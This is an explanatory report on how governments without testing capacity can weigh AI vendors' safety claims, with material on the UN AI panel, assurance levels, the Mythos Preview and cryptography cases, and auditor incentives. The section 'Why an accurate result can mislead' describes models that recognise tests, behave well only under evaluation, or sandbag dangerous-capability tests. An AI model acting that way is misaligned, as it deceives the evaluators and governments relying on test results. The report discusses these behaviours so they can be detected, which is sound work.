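# How governments that cannot test AI systems can judge vendors' safety claims

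## Why most governments cannot check AI safety claims themselves

Governments buy AI systems, license them for sale, and use software that detects AI-made text, images and sound. The companies that sell these products also produce most of the evidence that the products are safe or accurate. To check that evidence independently, a government needs trained staff, computing power and access to the product, and most governments are short of at least one of these.

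In an invented example, a recording spreads by phone four days before a national vote. In it, a candidate seems to offer money for ballots, but the candidate says it is fake. The election authority has a safety report, a detector and a watermark checker from an AI company. In the report, the company says its voice model refuses to imitate politicians. The detector gives a 71 per cent chance that AI made the recording, and the checker finds no watermark. Nobody at the authority knows whether the 71 per cent figure is reliable for a compressed phone recording in the country's second language, whether a watermark would survive five rounds of forwarding, or whether the company ever tested the refusals in a language other than English. A wrong judgement would either let a vote-buyer go free or help to smear an innocent candidate.

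Similar cases have happened. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, cites a count of 82 deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024. Shortly before one parliamentary election, AI-made audio impersonating an opposition figure circulated. The Panel also warns that once people know fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake, an effect known as the "liar's dividend".

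The company in the example is the *vendor*, which here means anyone who develops or sells an AI system or the tool for checking it. *Verification* means using evidence the vendor does not control to find out whether a claim about an AI system is true. *Assurance* is broader. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a study by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, defines it as assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and communicating the result, and counts a developer's own internal testing as one form of it. The safety report on the official's desk is therefore assurance, but neither it nor any further material from the same vendor is verification, because the vendor controls the evidence.

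A *detector* estimates from the content alone whether AI made a recording, so it will give an answer about any recording and will sometimes be wrong. A *watermark* is a hidden signal that the generating system puts into its output, which a matching checker can find later. If the checker finds nothing, the recording may be genuine, another company's model may have made it, or editing may have destroyed the signal.

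*Verification dependence* is a state's reliance on the vendor, or on another state, for the evidence it uses to judge the vendor's claims. A *relying state* is a government that must act on a safety claim it cannot test alone.

Governments that cannot check a vendor's safety claims often also depend on the vendor for the product itself, but these are separate problems. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, backed a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted it to be "a condition of the sale". The switch would not help Barbados judge when to stop using a model. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, remove much of the supply dependence because, as the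 Panel points out, the vendor cannot revoke access to them. But a government running one may still not know whether it gives dangerous medical advice in the local language. If local developers train the model further, they can weaken its safeguards, and the vendor's test results will no longer describe the version in use.

### What the UN panel found

The General Assembly set up the Panel in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations (2026). The report they released in July 2026 is preliminary, and a full one is due in 2027. Their mandate does not cover military AI.

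According to the Panel, AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems. Some laws compel disclosure, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves, with no standard evaluation and no outside check. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent third parties assess, and concludes that confidence in AI safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for that conclusion, but the report's first author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel, so the two documents should not count as independent sources.

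Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to understand rapid technological change and adapt their rules to it, according to the Panel. Its source is a 2024 journal article, which cannot account for anyone hired since, and the summary of the Panel's report says only that "many advanced economies" lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce* (Chowdhury and Das, 2026) reports that the European Union has an AI Office of around 140 people, but that only eight of its 27 member states had formally designated national enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline for all of them to do so. Countries must also staff these bodies, which is harder than designating them.

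The vendor is usually foreign because most notable AI models come from two countries. According to the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private companies accounted for 91 per cent of the total. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent.

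For almost every government, the engineers who know how a model was built work under another state's laws. The computing figures are less directly relevant to verification, because a tester in Nairobi can rent machines in Virginia. But renting makes the government depend on a second foreign supplier, and the Panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

### What testing takes

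In the Partnership on AI study, Dias examines what is missing in practice, drawing on interviews with 20 practitioners from civil society, assurance firms and universities in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The sample is small for three continents, and people who do assurance for a living have some reason to want more of it, so the study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common each one is.

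Skilled people are the scarcest resource. Testing a model takes someone who knows machine learning, can write the software that feeds it thousands of prompts, and knows enough statistics to recognise noise in the results. Judging its effect on users takes lawyers, social scientists and specialists in the field where the system will be used. Dias describes training that few can afford and professionals who leave for better pay in richer countries. Budgets are also small. Initial public allocations for this kind of work came to roughly 2 million dollars in India and 7 million in Brazil, compared with 65 million for the United Kingdom's AI safety institute and 82 million for the American one in 2025.

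How much of an obstacle computing power is depends on the model. A closed model runs on the vendor's machines, and the tester pays for each query. To test an open-weight model, the tester has to obtain at least four to eight GPUs, the processors that run AI models, for a medium to large model, and dozens for the largest. Google's cloud service rents GPUs for 500 to 64,000 dollars a month. Dias reports that testing 30 models on 42 scenarios with HELM, a Stanford University test suite, cost 38,001 dollars in access fees for the closed models and took an estimated 19,500 hours of GPU time for the open ones.

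A shortage of computing power, which many interviewees called a major challenge, is plainly one for a university group or a charity but less clearly one for a government. A finance ministry can afford the 38,000 dollars that paid for queries to a whole set of models, but it cannot hire a team at short notice to interpret the results. Testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, costs more because it requires purpose-built environments. The Panel describes these as more expensive than a knowledge quiz, and few organisations have paid for them.

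Governments also need test data in local languages, and for many languages nobody has made any. Making it takes a lot of work, as India's evaluators found when they adapted BBQ, a standard test of social bias that covers race, religion, age and several other categories but not caste. They went through the question templates by hand, adding some and dropping others. Annotators then checked that the questions made sense in India, and translators checked machine translations into seven languages. After that, the evaluators still had to devise new measures before they could run the first experiment.

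The work matters because safety results in English do not carry over to other languages. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. In an example it gives from Tigrinya, which some 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An English-language safety report can therefore be accurate but of little use to a health ministry in Asmara. Evaluations of detectors have a similar weakness. According to Dias, they usually leave out poor-quality files, several layers of manipulation, and the range of languages and cultures in which people in developing countries encounter fakes. The 71 per cent figure in the election example has this problem.

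The relying state does, however, have native speakers of its languages, whom the vendor may lack. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, summarising a later paper by the Panel, notes that test sets made with native speakers let a country see for itself how a system performs. Without needing a supercomputer, the Indian group Tattle Civic Tech worked with Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and members of affected communities to produce about a thousand prompts on hate speech and sex-related crimes.

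The remaining obstacle in the study is political. The EU's AI Act, which requires foreign companies to give authorities documentation on their models, drew threats of tariffs. Dias infers that a developing country making the same demands could expect similar treatment and would have less bargaining power, especially if it relied on foreign aid. This argument by analogy is hard to test, because a government that decides not to ask for a document leaves little trace of the decision. If Dias is right, some states that could afford testers will still not demand the evidence those testers need.

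### Three kinds of relying state

A country's income is a rough guide to which AI safety claims its government can check. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) warn against treating developing countries as one group, because India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates have capabilities and room for manoeuvre that Fiji does not. It is more useful to ask what a government could do with a vendor's claim than how rich the country is.

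**States with no testers** can require a vendor to submit a safety assessment, but the office that receives it cannot tell a good one from a bad one. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants in Bangladesh, describe a national AI policy there that proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems. The planned data authority will probably open with a dozen officials from an existing government division, most with no background in machine learning. Ghana and Rwanda each promised a Responsible AI Office, but neither was operating as of April 2026. Rwanda estimated that its AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years and had raised $1.2 million by 2023. Indonesia's strategy, launched in 2020, called for an ethics council that did not yet exist. Local universities may be able to help such governments judge the assessments they receive.

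States with a small team can check some claims. According to Dias, Kenya is the only developing country in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its communications regulator also runs a sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. Orembo, who sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, welcomes both steps in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), but says they still require the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems (the most capable ones). A small team could run a few hundred of its own recordings through a detector, or test a chatbot with Swahili prompts through an ordinary paid account, but it could hardly repeat a vendor's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

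**States with a capable institute but no right of access** need the vendor's permission to test its models. Safety institutes examine models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo notes. A company can therefore restrict or end that access. Even the European Union struggled in 2026 to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), which suggests that they found voluntary access insufficient.

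A government can fall into different groups for different products. A country where nobody can examine a frontier model may have broadcast engineers who can competently test an audio detector. A wealthy institute with no Tigrinya speakers is not much better placed to test a Tigrinya health chatbot than an office with no testers.

### When relying on specialists is safe

There is a reasonable case that most governments don't need to be able to check AI safety claims themselves. Few countries test every aircraft they import, and many medicine regulators rely on the work of better-staffed ones. Vendors sell the same model to everybody, so 190 national test programmes would mostly repeat one another. Orembo, who does not defend the present arrangements, thinks it unlikely that all 54 African countries could set up sophisticated evaluation institutes, and prefers a single regional one. Dias concedes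 that hunger and ethnic violence naturally come first for the poorest states.

A government can also choose products that are easier to check. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel's November 2026 brief recommends no single route to AI and notes that countries can build narrow systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models. A general chatbot comes with hundreds of claims, while a tool that only reads retinal scans comes with one main claim, which a hospital can check against its own doctors' diagnoses.

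This argument is right about cost but weak on who the specialist is. Passengers who trust an aircraft rely on someone besides the manufacturer, but in the situation the Panel describes, the expert on the model's safety is mostly the company selling it. Relying on specialists is safe when several conditions hold, and so far AI meets them poorly.

The specialist has to be independent of the vendor. Dias thinks credibility depends on this and wants governments to support and oversee outside assurers, including private firms, universities and civil society groups. Someone must also check that these assurers are competent, which is the purpose of accreditation. Many certification bodies in developing countries lack the money and staff to work on AI at all, and the Panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic". At Bridgetown the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked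 states to develop a common framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposal is so far only a call to begin talks, but the framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models.

The tests must also cover the system as the relying state will use it. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm elsewhere, because the harm comes as much from the institutions and people around the model as from the model itself. For example, a credit-scoring system might shut out informal workers, or a welfare system might offer no appeal. A foreign institute, however good, is badly placed to notice either problem, so the relying state must do this part of the work itself. This is also the part that a small team can do.

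Finally, a bad result has to have consequences. Orembo thinks transparency reports and voluntary commitments work only where courts, data protection authorities and a free press can act on them. Mottley's cut-off right produces no evidence, but it matters here because a ministry that learns from another country's institute that its chatbot is unsafe will need a contract that lets it switch the chatbot off.

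## Reading a safety claim and the evidence behind it

Suppose a vendor offers a chatbot to a health ministry and claims that "the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests". Most people in the country use one of two national languages, but the vendor tested the model in English. A ministry official has to find out what the 99% is a percentage of before they can ask whether it is true.

### Breaking the claim into parts

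"The model" may refer to several products, because vendors run many versions at once, including cheaper variants, previews for partners and copies adapted for one customer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an inspector can be right about the best-known version and still miss a riskier one. Even a single version behaves differently depending on the vendor's standing instructions, the filters on questions and answers, and the tools the model may use. If the vendor tested with a strict filter and the ministry's contract provides a looser one, the 99% figure applies to a different product. The official therefore needs the version number and settings used in the test, and a contract that promises the same ones.

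"Dangerous requests" means the requests on the vendor's own list. Suppose the list has 2,000 requests, 200 in each of ten categories, and the model answered 20 of them. If the failures are spread evenly, the model refuses 99% of requests in every category. If all 20 are about overdoses, it refuses only 90% of overdose requests, which matter more to a health ministry than most of the other categories. The vendor already has the results by category, so it has no good reason to withhold them.

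There is no figure for the two national languages, and the UN panel's findings suggest that the English figure would be too high for them. Suppose 70 per cent of the dangerous requests will arrive in the national languages and the model refuses 90 per cent of those. The overall refusal rate is then 0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 90, or about 93 per cent, and the model answers seven dangerous requests in a hundred instead of one. The 90 per cent is a guess, but it affects the result far more than anything the vendor measured. The users may differ too. A nurse and a suicidal teenager can type the same question about a maximum dose but should get different answers.

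The way a test measures refusals can inflate the score. If software counts any reply with an apology as a refusal, a reply that apologises and then answers the harmful question will pass. A model can also score well by refusing too much, and one that refuses everything scores 100 per cent. The official should read fifty of the replies and ask who or what graded them and what share of harmless questions the model refused.

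Test conditions matter because people who want a dangerous answer try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent. The same wording may fail every time, while a person who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this calculation suggests. Brundage and colleagues add that a model which refuses harmful requests in a single chat may still help when someone builds it into a system that chains many steps.

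Lastly, the ministry has to compare 99 per cent with something. If the previous version refused 99.8 per cent, the new one answers five times as many dangerous requests. The ministry may care more about how the new version compares with whatever its citizens use for medical advice now.

After this exercise the claim might read: "In March, version 4.1, with the standard filter on, declined 1,980 of 2,000 single English requests from the vendor's own list, and another model graded the replies." This version is less impressive, but someone could check every part of it. The official writes "not tested" for the national languages.

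### Ranking the evidence

Evidence is useful to the extent that it would have looked different if the claim were false. Vendors of safe and unsafe models can both print "99%", so the figure alone should hardly change the official's opinion. The official should compare the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true with the chance if it is false. For a vendor's unsupported statement, the two chances are nearly equal, though a legal penalty for false statements increases the difference slightly.

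The vendor's documents are somewhat better because they contain details that can conflict with the claim or with each other. If a test report lists the languages tested, the ministry can check whether its own were included. But the ministry cannot tell from the documents what the vendor left out, and many are vague about what the vendor has promised to do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of that vagueness. It scores the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, which are the policies that set out how each company will handle catastrophic risks. The 65 weighted criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The study gives supporting quotations and reasons for every score, so readers can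 find where they disagree.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8; the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54, so an impossible standard is not the only reason for the low marks. No company scored as much as 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet thought of. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about serious steps like pausing development, and an official cannot hold a company to commitments worded that way. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later revisions without a clear justification.

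The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework says. The scoring also involves judgement, and most of the authors worked at SaferAI, which had published earlier ratings of its own. Companies may have revised their frameworks since. Still, an official can spend an afternoon reading a framework and confirm the finding that the wording is too loose to check. Loose wording also matters legally because, according to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

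Tests run through the public interface with an ordinary account produce the first evidence in this ranking that the vendor does not write. A nurse with a list of questions can find out whether the chatbot gives out lethal doses in a national language. But an ordinary user cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply, which matters if the vendor later loosens the filter. The user also cannot examine versions that the vendor keeps for internal use.

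With internal access, an evaluator (a body that tests AI systems or inspects a vendor's safety work) can switch the filters off, read the model's reasoning and compare the vendor's records with its claims. But the findings apply only to the system as it was during the test. Continuing inspection ranks highest because it can also reveal what the vendor changes later.

This order holds for claims about a vendor's product as a whole. It partly reverses for the ministry's most urgent question, because the ministry could learn more about how the product works in the national languages from a few hundred questions typed by local nurses than from a year of inspection by people who speak only English.

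### What the four assurance levels support

Brundage and colleagues divide the upper part of this ranking into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels are meant for audits of frontier model developers and indicate how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusion. A high level does not mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor.

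| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, with several versions and the option of switching filters off | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
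| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months or more on systems and company practice, with internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set; policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
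| AAL-4, very high | Inspects continuously through several independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced visits | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor looks for mistakes and carelessness and assumes that the company is not actively lying. From AAL-3 up, the auditor tries to detect lies. A state that distrusts the vendor, or the vendor's government, therefore gets less assurance from an AAL-2 report than its length might suggest. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can.

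A typical AAL-1 conclusion is that auditors with three weeks and remote access found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding supports continuing to use the system for now, but not a claim that the company is safe or that the system cannot help with such attacks. At AAL-2, an auditor could report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

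In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They put AAL-3 at early 2027 and AAL-4 at late 2027 at the soonest, if significant investment began quickly. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for evaluators, which would gain from more auditing.

AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale, requires more than a paying customer gets, so a ministry testing through an ordinary account does not meet it. The ministry can still use the scale to read other people's reports. A certificate should state its level, the version examined, the date, and the assumptions under which the finding holds. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail, which can happen within days or weeks. If the version is missing, the ministry cannot tell when the certificate has stopped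 applying.

### Why an accurate result can mislead

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, because test questions often contain something artificial, such as an invented company or a password left in plain view. If training has rewarded a model for behaving well in such settings, it may refuse harmful requests in tests but comply with them elsewhere, in which case the 99 per cent figure measures only its behaviour in tests. In a test of dangerous skills, the model may instead perform below its real ability, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at AAL-2 to look for sandbagging using access to the model's internal workings.

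An easier check is to read the reasoning that many models write before they answer, where they sometimes remark that they seem to be in a test. The number of these remarks is only a minimum count of the tests a model recognises, because it can recognise a test without saying so. If the number falls from one version to the next, the new version may notice fewer tests or may just mention fewer. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, discusses this trend under the name "verbalized evaluation awareness". The ministry has a modest advantage because questions that real patients have asked, with the names removed, look like ordinary use.

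The vendor also chooses which results to release. Suppose a model's true refusal rate is 97 per cent and the vendor tests it on ten sets of 200 requests. The model has about a 6 per cent chance of scoring 99 per cent or better by luck on any one set, and about a 46 per cent chance of doing so on at least one of the ten. If the vendor publishes only that set's result, the result will be genuine, the test will have been run properly, and nothing in the report will look wrong.

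Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld unfavourable findings. Outside testers do not fully solve this, because developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The official can ask the vendor for a list of every safety test it ran on the version for sale, including any with unpublished results, and for a signed statement that the list is complete. The vendor could still give a false list, but that would breach a contract, whereas leaving a bad result off a marketing page would not.

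### Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and claimed that it showed "a leap" in the ability to find software weaknesses and work out how to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. A vendor may have reasons to exaggerate a model's danger as well as its safety. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the role of humans were unclear.

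Most governments were in the same position as that sceptic. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is a good example of how much a research group can conclude from public evidence alone.

Epoch AI first split the claim into two skills, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. An attacker needs both, but the evidence for them differed.

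For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen standard tests into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Some people had found the two models equally good, partly because, according to Epoch AI, they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing members received in April. The choice of tests also contributed to the disagreement, because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests, which therefore could not show a difference between them.

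Some of this evidence came from the vendors. Epoch AI took many scores from companies' own reports and read others off published charts. One of the four tests that contributed most to the jump was Anthropic's own, and the model's perfect score on it came from a remark in an Anthropic post. Another came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested the model itself. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The conclusion about exploits therefore doesn't depend only on Anthropic's word, although the exact figure of seven months partly depends on it.

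The evidence on finding flaws looked more dramatic but justified weaker conclusions. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder, and nobody had run an older model on the same budget for comparison. Mythos Preview added little where earlier tools had already searched thoroughly. In curl, a heavily checked code library, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models had been too, and that its advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

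An official responsible for a government network would most like to know whether the model could break into it. Quinn reports that even the British testers, who had access to Mythos Preview, could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. A relying state could still have concluded in June that its agencies would have to install security updates faster once such models became widely available. It did not need access to the model to reach that conclusion, but it did need an analyst who could separate the two skills and notice the two versions, and it had to wait two months.

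### When the vendor withholds the evidence for security

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that gives readers far less evidence to assess. According to the version on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026), researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public, and do not affect the new American standards for *post-quantum* cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. They urged everyone to move to those standards sooner. They did not name the affected methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

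The official can ask the same questions about this claim as about the chatbot's 99 per cent, but will find almost no answers. The companies do not name the models or say how much computing power an attack needs. "Weaknesses" could mean anything from a practical break to a slight speed-up of an attack that would still take centuries.

Other bodies have confirmed parts of the story, but they are not independent of one another. The NSA, the American signals-intelligence agency, and two other US agencies said on 2 December that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which they described as an assessment made in consultation with the companies. In Britain, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports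 that his agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, but does not report whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that his company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem covers RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two very widely used families of methods. These statements make it unlikely that the companies invented the discovery. They are weaker evidence that the threat is not immediate, because that judgement comes from the companies and from their *supplier state*, the government with legal power over them.

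The case for secrecy is still strong. A company can repair a faulty program in days, but replacing a cryptographic method means changing every device and service that uses it, which takes years. Publishing the attack first would help whoever moved fastest, often an attacker. Anthropic's openness about other attacks fits this explanation better than it fits habitual secrecy. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. In the week of the joint statement, Anthropic also had papers publicly available on attacks against the mathematics behind the new standards.

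Secrecy also has drawbacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. That is true of the public evidence, but it does not settle what the secret evidence contains. Secrecy also works only for a time. The companies argue that slowing research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and if they are right, someone else will find these weaknesses.

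A relying state's security agency can still ask the companies or the US government, in confidence, which methods are affected, whether an attack needs a quantum computer, and whether it threatens messages recorded years ago. It can also ask who outside the companies has checked the work and when the companies expect to publish it. Britain got some answers because it has a close intelligence partnership with the United States. A state without one may get none, and should then record the claim as unverified.

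A demonstration can sometimes replace disclosure. As *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys and signs real messages. A state agency might not even need the code. It could create a new key pair, keep the secret key, and send the company the public key with a message of the agency's choosing. A valid signature from the company would show that it can forge signatures, without revealing how. This works only for practical attacks. If the discovery only makes an infeasible attack somewhat easier, the evidence is a mathematical proof. A computer can check the proof, but experts must still confirm that the theorem it proves is the one that matters, and the proof would probably reveal the method.

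The companies' own conduct is also evidence. They say they are moving up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, and outsiders can observe part of it because a website reveals which method it uses whenever a browser opens a secure connection. Britain has kept its end-of-2030 target for its most important systems. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that Germany's authorities do not rule out shortening their deadlines.

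A ministry can act on this claim without being convinced of it, because quantum computers would eventually have forced it to replace its old cryptography anyway. If the companies are wrong, it will have spent the money earlier than necessary and perhaps made mistakes by rushing. If they are right and it waits, it may expose medical and diplomatic records that it can never make secret again, since the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. It makes sense to start with the records that must stay secret longest and keep asking for the evidence.

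## Who pays the checker and what each party gains

In the cryptography case, the two companies that made the claim also held nearly all the evidence for it. Buyers of AI systems usually face a similar problem. How far they should trust the evidence depends partly on what the people who produced it stand to gain.

### Safety as a credence good

A buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it, but never finds out whether some other purchases were worth buying. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these *credence goods* in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased, so only the surgeon knows if the operation was necessary.

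AI safety is largely a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, because serious failures are rare. Suppose a health chatbot gives a fatal answer once in 100,000 conversations, and a ministry's users hold 20,000 conversations a year. The ministry has an 82 per cent chance of a year without a death. If the chatbot were ten times safer, the chance would be 98 per cent. A year without a death is therefore weak evidence of which chatbot the ministry bought, and if a patient does die, the family may never mention the chatbot. A ministry can more easily judge claims it can test on its own, such as a claim that the chatbot refuses overdose questions in Swahili.

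A seller of credence goods has a reason to overstate their quality. Suppose an exaggerated safety claim earns a vendor $10 million in profit, the buyer has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, and exposure would cost the vendor $50 million in penalties and lost business. The expected cost is $5 million, so exaggerating is profitable. It stops being profitable if the chance of discovery rises above 20 per cent, or the cost of exposure above $100 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million for a company that violates its own safety framework barely changes this calculation.

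Few vendors are this calculating, and many of their staff care a great deal about safety. But a team under pressure to launch can pick whichever of several reasonable tests most favors its product and sincerely believe the result.

### The interests of each party

| Party | What it gains from a favourable verdict | What a wrong favourable verdict costs it | What it would be most believable saying |
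|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Sales, an earlier release, lighter regulation | Lawsuits and lost customers, if someone traces the harm | That its own product fails |
| Evaluator the vendor pays | The fee, the next contract, continued access | Its reputation, if someone else repeats the test | That a client's product fails |
| Supplier state | Exports and influence abroad | Some embarrassment, while foreigners suffer much of the harm | That its own company's product is unsafe, or a rival country's is safe |
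| Relying government | A success for a project it has announced | Harm to its citizens, and the blame | That its own project should stop |

The last column matters because a statement that costs the speaker something is harder to explain away.

Officials can easily forget that their own government also has an interest in the result. A health minister who has already promised the chatbot on television wants a favorable safety report. In the election example, an authority whose staff owe their jobs to the governing party may hope the detector finds the recording fake. The usual remedy is to give the assessment to an office that neither chose the product nor answers to the person who did, and to write down the passing standard before the results arrive.

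A vendor that sells both a generator of synthetic content and a detector has conflicting interests. ElevenLabs, which sells voice-cloning software, released a tool in 2023 that recognises audio made with that software. Such a company can train its detector on unlimited samples of known origin, which no outsider can do as well. It also gains from advertising a high detection rate, because regulators will worry less about a generator whose output is easy to spot. But when a damaging fake is circulating, a positive result ties the company's product to the scandal. An election authority should ask for separate detection rates for the vendor's own output and for other companies' output. It could also get a second opinion from a firm that sells only detectors, though such a firm sells more when people believe fakes are widespread.

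### The Gujarat audit trial

The best evidence on whether changing how checkers are paid changes what they find comes from audits of factory pollution in India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose its auditor, paid the fee and could hire a different firm the next year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to try an alternative on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

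They left about half the plants under the old rules. For the others, they changed several things at once. A lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, and a common fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then revisited some of the plants and measured the same chimneys. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to these repeat checks earned more.

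In ordinary audits, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report a reading as compliant. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

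Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the fund paid them than where the plant did, so a lack of skill cannot explain the false readings. Because the reforms came as a package, we cannot tell from the trial how much each one contributed. Repeat checks are probably effective even when infrequent. If a second team repeats one audit in five at random, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

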